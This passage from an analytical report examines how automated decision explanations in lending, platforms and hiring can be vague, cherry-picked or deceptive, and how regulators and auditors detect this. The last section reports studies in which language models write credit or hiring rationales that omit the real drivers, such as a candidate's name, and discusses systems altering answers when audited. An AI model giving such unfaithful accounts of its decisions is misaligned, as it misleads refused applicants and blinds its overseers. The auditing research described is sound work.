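The CFPB also ran regressions on Citibank's application data, which showed that the bank refused applicants with Armenian-sounding surnames significantly more often than similar applicants with other surnames. Suppose a bank refuses 30 of every 100 applicants with other surnames and 45 of every 100 similar applicants with Armenian-sounding ones. The surname then seems to have made the difference for about 15 of the 45. The regression can't identify which 15, and the other 30 may have received accurate letters. The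 staff messages show intent, but only for the few decisions they mention.

No single applicant could have worked this out, because "possible credit abuse", the reason the first employee settled on, would have sounded plausible to someone who didn't know how the bank had treated other applicants.

The senators who in 1976 required lenders to explain their decisions expected the requirement to reduce discrimination. Citibank staff instead responded by looking for acceptable wording, and the discrimination went on for about seven years. One bank's case doesn't show how common this is, and a lender that dropped a prejudice because it couldn't give that prejudice as a reason would never appear in an enforcement order.

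Managers at a lender that uses an algorithm could have the same motive, since they might also know of a reason they can't admit to. But the method investigators used to uncover the Citibank case may not work as well there. Developers of a scoring model decide once, before launch, which phrase stands for which input, and the software repeats their choice in every letter, so nobody has to ask a colleague for reasons each time.

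According to the CFPB, Citibank paid a $24.5 million penalty, and harmed customers were to receive $1.4 million. The order also required the bank to monitor what its underwriters said and wrote, and to test its manual decisions statistically at least once a year. In October 2025, less than two years after that order, the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended those obligations and waived any alleged failure to comply with them. The agency noted that Citibank had paid and had taken steps to prevent further violations.

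### Unexplained card refusals in Berlin and Hamburg

In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI) fined a bank 300,000 euros over one credit card application. The bank's software had refused a customer with a high income and a good credit history. He asked why, didn't get a proper answer, and complained. BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024) does not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies it in the entry *Deutsche Kreditbank*.

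Accounts differ slightly on what the bank told him. The authority says the bank refused to give him comprehensible information about the reasons. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2023) writes that the bank disclosed generic information about its scoring and nothing specific to his application. If the consultancy is right, the explanation was vague and left out the actual reasons, much like the general answers some people say they got from SCHUFA.

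IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* quotes the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner". An authority can tell whether an explanation is comprehensible by reading it, but to tell whether it is valid, the authority has to know how the software reached the decision. Validity was not really at issue in this case, because the bank had given no specific reasons to test.

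Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine, of 492,000 euros, on an unnamed financial company in 2025. The case resembled the Berlin one but involved several customers. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), software had refused their card applications despite their good credit, and the company did not adequately meet its duties when they asked for reasons. The authority didn't publish what the company told them, so the company's explanations may have been missing or just vague.

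Both fines were large by the standards of the authorities that imposed them. The Berlin fine made up more than half of the 549,410 euros that the authority imposed on private bodies in 2023, and the Hamburg fine made up nearly two-thirds of that authority's total for the first nine months of 2025. But fines of this size give a bank a much stronger reason to answer letters properly than to rebuild a model. Replacing a model cost $2 million in the earlier hypothetical example, so a bank could avoid another 300,000-euro fine far more cheaply by training its staff to explain the model it already has.

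The Hamburg company seems to have responded in this way. It made considerable efforts to improve how it handles people's rights in automated decisions, so the authority substantially reduced the fine. The authority did not mention any change to the software that had refused the customers, or say why people with good credit had been refused. The reason might have been a mistake in the model or a lawful business choice.

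In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had broken the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions by scoring a person whom an energy supplier then rejected. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more. The restriction could force a change in the scoring process, but it came from the rule against certain automated decisions, so KSV1870 couldn't have avoided it by giving a better explanation.

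### How far explanation mattered in the Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest fine in this field, 824,990,000 euros, on Uber because software had blocked drivers' accounts without human involvement between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the decisions included temporary blocks for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings.

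EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two legal grounds. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and Article 13 covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The Dutch authority found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, though this was apparently the lesser finding.

The published accounts of the Uber decision describe no comparison between the reasons drivers received and what had triggered the blocks, so the finding counts as missing or vague information, not as a false reason given to a particular driver. Article 13 requires general information in advance, whereas the Berlin customer wanted to know about a decision the bank had already made. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the authority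 did not say how much of the fine was for this finding.

Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That number covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, which Uber says were usually brief.

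Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB. If people now review these blocks, the law has changed how Uber makes decisions, but mostly through the restriction on automation. A company can satisfy that restriction by adding a human reviewer and keeping the same software to flag drivers.

The Dutch authority has since opened a consultation, in April 2026, on a draft about the right to an explanation, including when a general account is enough and how far trade secrets limit disclosure. That month it published a survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them. If people know as little about their right to an explanation, most poor explanations will never be reported to a regulator. PPC Land reports that the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03% of data protection cases between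 2018 and 2023.

### Why people saw an advert or a video

Researchers have compared individual explanations with known facts, which these regulators apparently did not do. The researchers worked on social media, where anyone can open an account or buy an advert. The stakes for users are much lower there than in lending, and the companies offered the explanations at least partly by choice.

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) is an early audit of the explanations Facebook gave people who clicked a button on an advert to find out why they were seeing it. The researchers recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that collected adverts and their explanations, then bought adverts aimed at those volunteers. Because they had chosen the targeting, they knew what a complete explanation should contain.

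Facebook's explanations were often incomplete. An advertiser could combine several attributes, but Facebook revealed only one of them besides basics such as age and location. When the attributes were of the same kind, it showed the most common one. Suppose that out of a million users, 600,000 like films and 2,000 have an interest in a rare illness, and an advertiser targets people with both interests. Facebook would show the interest in films, even though that criterion excludes only 40% of users and the illness criterion excludes 99.8%.

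That explanation is true but leaves out what mattered most. Andreou and colleagues warned that an advertiser could exploit the rule by adding a common attribute to hide a sensitive one. They didn't show that Facebook had designed the rule for that purpose. American lenders have less freedom to choose what they explain, because they must disclose the factors that counted most against the applicant.

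Some explanations were also more directly misleading. They suggested that the advertiser "may" have chosen attributes that the researchers had never selected. The word "may" makes such a statement hard to call false, but a reader would probably misunderstand the targeting.

The experiment could check only the advertiser's part of the process, because buying adverts doesn't reveal how Facebook's software chooses which eligible people see them. The results are also old. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to tell users the main parameters that determined who was shown an advert, so an explanation that was voluntary in 2018 is now partly a legal duty in Europe.

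Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran a similar test on TikTok in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. TikTok lets users ask why it recommended a video. The researchers used automated accounts, so they had a full record of what each account had watched, liked or commented on. Many of the explanations were generic. Others cited behaviour that had never happened, such as comments from accounts that had never commented.

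This method can detect a false explanation only when the account never did what the explanation cites. If an account had liked one cooking video and TikTok cited its likes, the researchers could not tell whether that like had influenced the recommendation. The true share of wrong explanations could therefore be higher than such a test finds. The errors seem more likely to come from carelessness, or from using one phrase for several different signals, than from an attempt to hide anything, since a user who has never commented can see that an explanation citing their comments is false.

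### Reasons for removing posts

The Digital Services Act also created the largest public collection of stated reasons for decisions. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons, including which rule the post broke and whether the platform used automation. Online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, must also send these statements to the European Commission's public database. The statements cover human decisions as well as automated ones.

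In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A notable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. For instance, X reported no use of automation to the database, although its transparency report described automated moderation.

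When two accounts from the same company conflict, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, but comparing them doesn't show which. The database also leaves out the posts, so a researcher who reads that a platform removed something for "hate speech" can't judge whether that reason was believable, let alone whether it was the real one.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) combined a legal analysis with data on 131 million statements from November 2023. It concluded that compliance was still problematic because the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Platforms could fill in the required fields with broad categories that told readers very little, so many statements were vague even where nobody could prove them wrong.

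Both studies cover the first months of a new system, and platforms may have improved since. Such research also depends on access that companies can obstruct. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the same Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data and for shortcomings in its archive of adverts.

### The findings side by side

These audits cannot show how common bad explanations are, because the data protection authorities acted on complaints and the CFPB chose which lenders to examine. The audits also differed in how likely they were to find serious faults. The Facebook and TikTok researchers could identify wrong explanations because they knew the advertisers' choices or the accounts' histories. In the published accounts of automated credit refusals, no regulator checked the stated reasons against the model, so the absence of wrong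 reasons from those rows is not evidence that the letters were accurate.

| Explanations | Who looked, and with what access | What they compared the explanations with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan refusals, reported in 2025 | CFPB examiners, who reviewed lenders' models and procedures | Lenders' evidence that their method picked accurate reasons | Unvalidated |
| Citibank card refusals by human staff, 2015–2021 | CFPB investigators, with staff messages and application data | What staff wrote to each other, and how the bank treated similar applicants | Deliberately false |
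| Automated card refusal, Berlin, 2023 | Data protection authority, after a customer's complaint | The GDPR's duty to explain | Missing, with some vague information |
| Automated card refusals, Hamburg, 2025 | Data protection authority, in proceedings with which the company cooperated | The GDPR's duty to explain | Missing or vague |
| Uber's automated account blocks, 2018–2022 | Dutch data protection authority, after a complaint for 171 drivers | The GDPR's duty to inform people in advance | Missing or vague (under appeal) |
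| Facebook adverts, 2018 | Researchers, with volunteers' browsers and their own adverts | Targeting that the researchers had chosen | Main drivers missing, some wrong or misleading |
| TikTok recommendations, 2024 | Researchers, with automated accounts | What each account had actually done | Vague, some wrong |
| Platforms' reasons for restricting posts, 2023 | Researchers, with the EU's public database | Platforms' own transparency reports, and the law's aims | Vague, some inconsistent and so partly wrong |

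## Choosing convenient reasons, concealing drivers, and what auditors can detect

A lender can often choose among several accurate explanations for a decision, so a regulator who compared the lender's letters with its model might find nothing false in a misleading letter.

### Several accurate letters for one refusal

Suppose a refused applicant scored 20 points for card use, 15 for length of history and 10 for recent inquiries on a three-factor scorecard. To find the principal reasons for the refusal, the lender checks how far each score falls below a benchmark. FinRegLab describes three benchmarks that lenders use: the average for all applicants, the average for applicants who just passed, and the maximum possible score.

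| Factor | Below the average applicant | Below those who just passed | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 35 − 20 = 15 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Length of history | 25 − 15 = 10 | 33 − 15 = 18 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 22 − 10 = 12 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 45 − 10 = 35 |

Her main reason is card use if the lender compares her with the average for all applicants, length of history if it compares her with the average for those who just passed, and inquiries if it uses the maximum. The official commentary on Regulation B gives the two averages as examples and allows other methods that produce substantially similar results. That condition doesn't narrow the choice much when the two examples give different reasons.

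A lender might prefer not to tell young people and recent immigrants that their short credit histories counted against them. If it compares each applicant with all applicants and gives two reasons per letter, this applicant's letter will truthfully cite card use and inquiries but leave out credit history. But the lender may instead have picked that benchmark years ago without thinking about young people.

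How a developer divides the inputs can also change the letter. Suppose she replaces the inquiries factor with two equal ones, inquiries from banks and inquiries from shops. The applicant now scores 5 on each, while the average applicant scores 11. Each shortfall is 6, which is less than the 10 for history, so the letter now cites card use and history. The applicant's total score and the decision stay the same.

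Adding the two shortfalls together under one reason would restore the original letter. Grouping often helps the applicant, as in the earlier bankruptcy example, but it can also remove a reason from the letter. If the applicant scores 8 points above average for opening few new accounts, and the lender groups new accounts with inquiries, the group's shortfall is only 4, and history again takes its place in the letter.

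FinRegLab warns that grouping inputs irresponsibly can obscure how a model works. It says each input should belong to only one reason, with very rare exceptions, and that a correlation between two inputs isn't enough to justify grouping them. These rules exclude the crudest choices, but they don't settle whether new accounts and inquiries belong together, which could reasonably be argued either way.

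The choice of benchmark matters for complex models as well. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* simulated a lender that used boosted trees and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. The researchers compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them similarly to the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the same 50 people but replacing the model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed it for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the letters much more than the model's errors did.

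In the most extreme case they found, an applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen people also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had missed payments, so compared with them, missed payments were the first reason listed and her card use counted slightly in her favour. The similar people had all missed payments but used only 27% of their limits, so compared with them, card use was listed first. Everyone in both groups had barely passed, so a rule telling lenders to compare applicants with such people would not have determined which reason her letter listed first.

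### Whether the law favours one comparison

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the purpose of a notice can narrow the choice. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and it should help her see where she fell short. They therefore favour comparing her with someone close to the approval line. By that argument, the letter in the scorecard example should lead with length of history.

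Their test case is a procedure from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure allows an applicant to be compared with a profile near the approval line, but the paper's illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input. An applicant who learns how she differs from such a strong borrower may not learn why she fell short of the approval line.

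Shanklin and colleagues reach no such answer for factors that work in combination. In their example, missed payments add 3 points to an applicant's risk score and inquiries add 2.5. A short history and high card use together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each, so a letter that gives two reasons cites missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the card use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either missed payments or inquiries would. If the card-use figure is wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

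The lender could instead rank the factors by how much correcting each one alone would help. That solves this case, but it fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. If an applicant has both, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place.

An auditor measuring faithfulness has the same difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example can illustrate this with two letters, one citing only missed payments and the other only short history. In one common test, the auditor keeps the cited factor and replaces everything else with an approved applicant's values. Missed payments still add 3 points and short history adds none, so the first letter does better. In another test, the auditor replaces only the cited factor, which removes 3 points for missed payments and 4 for short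 history, so the second letter does better. A lender that can choose its own test could report whichever one its letters pass.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations leave a similar choice, and they matter in Europe because the EU Court suggested that something like them might satisfy the GDPR. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a formal definition of choosing them selectively. For an applicant x, the possible explanations are

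$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x)\mid f\in\mathcal{F},\ A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

where F contains the models the lender considered and A contains its explanation methods. Many methods involve chance, so each random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) counts as a separate method. The lender ranks the explanations by some rule, such as preferring the fewest changes. An explanation is cherry-picked if the lender reports it although another one ranks higher.

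One of their examples is a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros in a temporary job. The lender's model would approve her if she earned 28,000 and were a man. It would also approve her if she earned 26,000, had a permanent job and were 31. A lender that prefers the fewest changes should report the first explanation, which has two changes instead of three. It is cherry-picking if it reports the second to avoid mentioning gender.

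However, the lender can look at the results and then announce a different rule. Suppose it says it prefers the smallest overall distance, after scaling each kind of change to run from 0 to 1, which is an ordinary rule to use. The explanation that mentions gender is then 1.044 away from her and the one the lender reported is 1.025 away, so the lender appears to have reported the right one. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure "omittance".

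Their definition assumes that the lender fixed a sound rule before it saw any explanations. A lender that openly decided from the start never to mention gender might not count as cherry-picking, even though its explanations would be just as misleading.

### What an auditor can detect with more or less access

Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor would do on the Adult dataset, which comes from US census records. Their hypothetical company wanted to avoid explanations that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship, so it generated ten explanations per person and reported the best one that mentioned none of the three.

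An auditor with the company's code, model, random seeds and stated rule can generate the same ten explanations and check the ranking. When the company claimed to prefer the smallest distance, this check exposed the false claim, because some of the reported explanations were clearly not the closest. When it claimed to prefer the fewest changes, many explanations tied, and the check revealed nothing for the first ten people but exposed the false claim for eight of the first 100.

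If 8% of cases would expose the company, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 43% of the time, while a sample of 50 would miss them all less than 2% of the time. An auditor with full access and a reasonable sample therefore has a good chance of catching a company that breaks its own stated rule, but she can't catch one that tried several rules and disclosed only the one that fitted.

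Detection becomes much harder if the company withholds its random seeds. The researchers ran the explanation software 200 times with different seeds, allowing it to change any input in half the runs and forbidding changes to sensitive inputs in the other half. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, even though it had fewer inputs to try. This can happen because the software stops at the first change that works. The variation between seeds was often larger than the effect of hiding the sensitive inputs, so an auditor can't infer much from the quality of the explanations.

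An auditor who has only the explanations usually can't prove anything, because some model and method could have produced any of them. Some false explanations are easier to catch if the company has publicly committed to using a simple kind of model. For example, if one applicant is told that a higher income would have got her approved, and another is told that a lower income would have, no linear scorecard could have produced both explanations. Applicants could discover this contradiction by comparing their letters, without seeing the model.

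These experiments used one dataset, which isn't about lending, and mostly one explanation tool. A method that always finds the best counterfactual would make it harder for the company to attribute a convenient explanation to chance, though the company could still choose the rule for which counterfactual counts as best.

### Detecting explanations that make unfair models look fair

Researchers have shown that a company can explain an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect this when the explanation is a surrogate model. In the paper's scenario, customers who suspect bias give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor then demands a simple model from the company that explains those decisions.

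Comparing the fairness of the two models isn't enough to prove deception, because even an honest surrogate tends to understate unfairness. Suppose the real model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. In both groups, an honest surrogate repeats 90% of the approvals and wrongly approves 10% of the people the real model refused. It approves 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. When the error rates are equal in both groups, the amount that disappears is

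$$\Delta_B - \Delta_I = \Delta_B\,(1+F-T)$$

Here Δ_B is the real model's gap, Δ_I is the surrogate's gap, T is the share of approvals that the surrogate repeats, and F is the share of refusals that it turns into approvals. In the example, the difference between the two gaps is 20 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 4 points. The difference would be zero only if the surrogate copied the real model perfectly.

Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore check whether the surrogate makes different mistakes in the two groups. The table compares the honest surrogate with a deceptive one that shows no gap.

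| Surrogate | Group | Approvals it repeats | Refusals it turns into approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Honest | 2 | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| Deceptive | 1 | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Deceptive | 2 | 95% | 20% | 50% |

The deceptive surrogate agrees with the real model 86% of the time and the honest one 90% of the time, so an auditor who checked only overall agreement might accept both. But the deceptive one errs against group 1 and in favour of group 2. The auditor measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

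$$D=\sum_{c} C_1(c)\,\ln\frac{C_1(c)}{C_2(c)}$$

C₁ and C₂ contain the rates T, F, 1 − T and 1 − F for the two groups. D is 0 for the honest surrogate and about 0.23 for the deceptive one. If D exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as deceptive.

In experiments with four types of complex model and three datasets, D rose as surrogates hid more of the gap. In one case, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled D. The researchers also considered a company that knows about the test and tries to pass it. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a surrogate with no gap for a model whose true gap was 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points, so it could still hide half the gap.

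A lower threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest companies. In their main results, Shamsabadi and colleagues report how far D moves and what a company can hide at each threshold, but not how often the test would flag an honest company or miss a dishonest one. A regulator would need those error rates before relying on the test in an enforcement case.

The test also assumes that decisions are yes or no, that there are two groups and that the auditor knows who belongs to each. That last assumption is a problem in lending, where Blattner and her co-authors had to infer race from names and addresses. Fairness here means equal approval rates, which is only one possible standard. A poor surrogate can also pass easily if its error rates are the same in both groups. If it reproduced 70% of the real model's approvals and turned 30% of the refusals into approvals, it would show a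 gap of only 8 points and D would be 0. To catch it, the auditor would have to notice that it disagreed with the real model 30% of the time.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested whether general measures of explanation quality can expose false explanations of individual decisions. One measure, AXE, always gave correct explanations a higher average score than false ones, and using it did not require knowing which were correct. This is promising, but an auditor normally has only the company's explanation, and to judge it by its score, she would need to know what score an honest one should get.

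### Auditing with prior knowledge

All these tests fail if the company's system behaves differently for the auditor than for customers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators usually have to announce audits in advance, which gives a company time to prepare. They studied whether an auditor can detect altered answers by comparing them with what she already knows about the task.

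The auditor's knowledge helps only if the company doesn't have it. If she checks the company's answers against a public dataset, the company can use the same dataset to find answers that look both fair and plausible. The researchers prove that this is always possible if the company knows exactly what the auditor would accept. They say the surrogate test has the same weakness because it relies on answers from the company's own model.

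They propose that the auditor privately collect cases for which she knows the right answer, then flag the company if it gets too many wrong. Suppose she has 1,000 cases and allows 150 errors, because the best available models make about that many. A company whose real model makes 120 errors can alter 30 answers without being flagged, even if every alteration is a mistake. If each group has 500 people, those 30 alterations can hide a gap of six percentage points.

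The auditor's chance of detecting altered answers depends on how much error she tolerates and how unequal the outcomes in her own data are. If her data shows no gap between the groups, she cannot detect the alterations, because they bring the company's answers closer to her data. In theory, the method never flags an honest company, but only because the researchers assume that every honest model stays within her error limit. An honest company with a mediocre model could exceed that limit in practice.

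In experiments with employment records and celebrity photographs, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, often nearly all of the original unfairness. More data solved the problem for one easy task, deciding whether a person was smiling. On the other tasks, a company could still hide some unfairness from an auditor with 5,000 cases.

Credit is probably more like the harder tasks. Even good models make many mistakes about who will default, so the auditor has to tolerate a lot of error. She also can't find out whether most refused applicants would have repaid. But in lending, refused applicants already have the lender's decision in writing, so she can include their original applications among her test cases and see whether the lender's system still refuses them for the same reasons.

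### What the remedies would miss

A regulator could prevent some of this by setting the explanation method in advance. If every lender had to compare applicants with the average of those who narrowly passed, the letter in the scorecard example would have to list length of history first. Hinns and colleagues recommend shared standards for sectors such as banking, covering the ranking rule, the explanation method and the types of model. They also want companies to declare their random seeds beforehand, or to combine results from many seeds.

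Fixing the method doesn't prevent a lender from splitting inquiries into two inputs or choosing a model that produces convenient reasons. If lenders may fix their own methods, a lender could also try all three benchmarks on last year's refusals, declare the one whose results it prefers, and then follow it faithfully. Having the regulator choose would be safer, but a bad choice would then affect every lender's letters.

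Requiring lenders to validate the reasons they give would catch different problems, such as an input assigned to the wrong phrase or a tool that does little better than chance. The CFPB demanded this of the car lenders it examined. But in the scorecard example, card use, history and inquiries would all pass FinRegLab's test, which swaps in a good applicant's values, because a good applicant would probably score better than this one on each.

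The lender can run the same test on reasons left out of the letter, to see whether any of them matters more. If the good applicants score near the maximum, inquiries would bring the largest improvement. A lender that measures shortfalls from the maximum would then pass the test. A lender that compares applicants with those who barely qualified might fail, even though the official commentary gives that method as an example. Because the test uses its own benchmark, it can't show neutrally which benchmark is right.

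An auditor with the model and the data could also work out which reasons thousands of past letters would have listed under each benchmark, and see which ones the lender's choice tends to leave out. Some lenders already have much of this data because they track how often each reason appears or check that similar applicants get similar reasons. If the lender's method nearly always removed the same awkward reason, and the lender had no good argument for using that method, the auditor would have grounds to investigate. She could also use an explainer aimed at her own concern, as Blattner and her co-authors proposed.

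But she can't tell from the model and data which other explanations the lender looked at and rejected. She would need records of its experiments, or messages like those from staff in the Citibank case. A single inspection also doesn't prevent the lender from changing its model the next month.

Cryptography could help show that an explanation came from the model the lender actually uses. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In *ExpProof* (2025), the lender first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents it from swapping them later. When a customer applies, the lender sends her a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. She can check the proof without seeing the weights. She also supplies a random number, apparently so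 that the lender can't choose the random samples that LIME uses.

This would prevent a bank from explaining one model while using another, if it had to attach a proof to every real decision. But the proof shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly. LIME did little better than chance on complex models in the FinRegLab and Stanford tests, so a customer could receive a poor explanation with a valid proof. The bank could also still print the wrong reason in the letter, unless the proof covered the step that turns inputs into standard phrases.

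A related system, *ZKBoost* (2026), lets a company prove that it trained an XGBoost model on a particular dataset without revealing either. That would stop the company from secretly adjusting the model by hand after training, but it wouldn't show that the dataset was fair or complete. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cryptographic audits were more intrusive and technically restrictive than ordinary ones, and that companies had yet to adopt them. Even if every lender used them, a lender could still train twenty models, compare the reasons they would produce, and commit to the one whose letters it liked best, and all its later proofs would be valid.

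## When a language model writes the reasons for its own decision

A conventional credit model outputs a number, so the lender needs a separate step to turn the model's workings into reasons, and an auditor can check that step. A language model can both make the decision and write the reasons. Given an applicant's file, it might output "decline" and add that her card balances are too high for her limits and her credit history is short. Both facts may be in the file, and both would be specific and lawful reasons for an adverse action notice. But if the model declined her because of her profession, the notice misstates the reasons even though the facts in it are correct.

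A scorecard's reasons come from the same points as its decision. A language model generates both its decision and its explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the decision. The explanation will usually read well whether or not it does. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* argues that this fluency makes an unfounded credit rationale dangerous, because it can be more persuasive than the correct one.

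A lender can reduce the risk by giving the language model a list of the factors that drove the decision and having it only put them into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* distinguishes this task from working out the factors without a list. An auditor can compare the letter with the list the lender supplied. If the language model made the decision itself, no such list exists until somebody measures how each input affects the model's answers.

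That measurement is harder when the application includes free text. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) points out that many explanation methods assume a table of clearly defined inputs. An applicant's two-page letter about losing her job contains many facts, and no single reason code represents the whole letter.

### Stated loan reasons and measured effects

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on loans from the American platform LendingClub. Without training on past loans, the models used 21 facts about each loan to estimate the chance that the borrower would repay in full. The researchers estimated Shapley values for 250 loans by changing the inputs and rerunning the models, which took about 440 runs per loan. They separately asked each model whether each input would help an application, hurt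 it or make no difference.

The answers about the loan's risk grade matched its measured effects. All three models also answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But in one of them, Gemma-2-9B, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. If a lender used that model and told a refused applicant that her ratio was too high, the reason would sound right even though the ratio had counted in her favour.

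Interest rates show why a reader would struggle to catch such errors. All three language models treated a high rate as a bad sign, as most people would. LightGBM, a conventional tree-based model trained on the same data, treated it as a good sign, possibly because the risk grade already captured most of the information in the rate. A reader would therefore be likely to doubt an accurate explanation of LightGBM's decision and believe a false one that called the high rate a bad sign.

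Much the same team ran a broader test in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), using four small models to predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They called an input's measured effect positive if its Shapley values rose with the input (a correlation above 0.1), negative if they fell (below −0.1), and neutral otherwise. The table shows how many of the 12 numeric inputs in the loan task each model described correctly.

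| Model | Asked for the direction only | Also asked for a short rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 7 |
| Random guessing, on average | 4 | 4 |

Across all three tasks, the models' average scores ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. With only 12 inputs, guessing would get seven or more right about 7% of the time, so the loan results are weak evidence that these models differ from guessing or from each other.

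A bigger limitation of the test is that the researchers asked each model what effect an input would have on the task in general, not why it had scored a particular applicant as it did. The results show that these models' general statements about credit are a poor guide to how they score loans, but the test didn't measure how many refusal letters would be wrong. The Shapley values are also rough estimates, and a U-shaped effect could count as neutral.

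The models were also small, and by late 2026 they were old. On the LendingClub loans, the best of the three had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for LightGBM, so a lender with past data would have had little reason to use any of them. But the suspected cause of the errors may apply more widely. AlMarri and colleagues think the answers reflect what an input's name suggests, and they propose replacing names that contain words such as "profit" or "liabilities" with neutral labels to reduce this bias.

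### Hiring decisions that changed with the candidate's name

A test of hiring decisions is closer to a refused applicant's situation, because it compares the reasoning for a decision with something that changed it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

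With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large when the researchers removed the diversity language from Meta's company description.

Karvonen and Marks then examined the reasoning that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote before deciding, in the conditions where the interview rates clearly differed. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can produce longer reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the decision, and they again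 found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning.

Suppose one of those rejections cited limited experience with cloud computing. The résumé shows the same limited experience under both names, so the statement is true, and an employer could lawfully reject someone for it. But the model offered an interview when the résumé carried the other name. The stated weakness may have contributed to the rejection, but it can't explain why the two decisions differed.

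Some of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, if the model's answers vary between runs. But chance would flip about as many in each direction, so it wouldn't produce a gap of 10 points or more.

This audit was easier in one respect than the investigation of Citibank. An auditor with access to a language model can rerun its decision on any applicant with a different surname, while the CFPB could compare similar applicants but couldn't rerun a human decision. The auditor still has to know which details to change. When Karvonen and Marks added an affiliation with a historically Black university to anonymised résumés, some models favoured those candidates too, so changing only the names could miss some of the bias.

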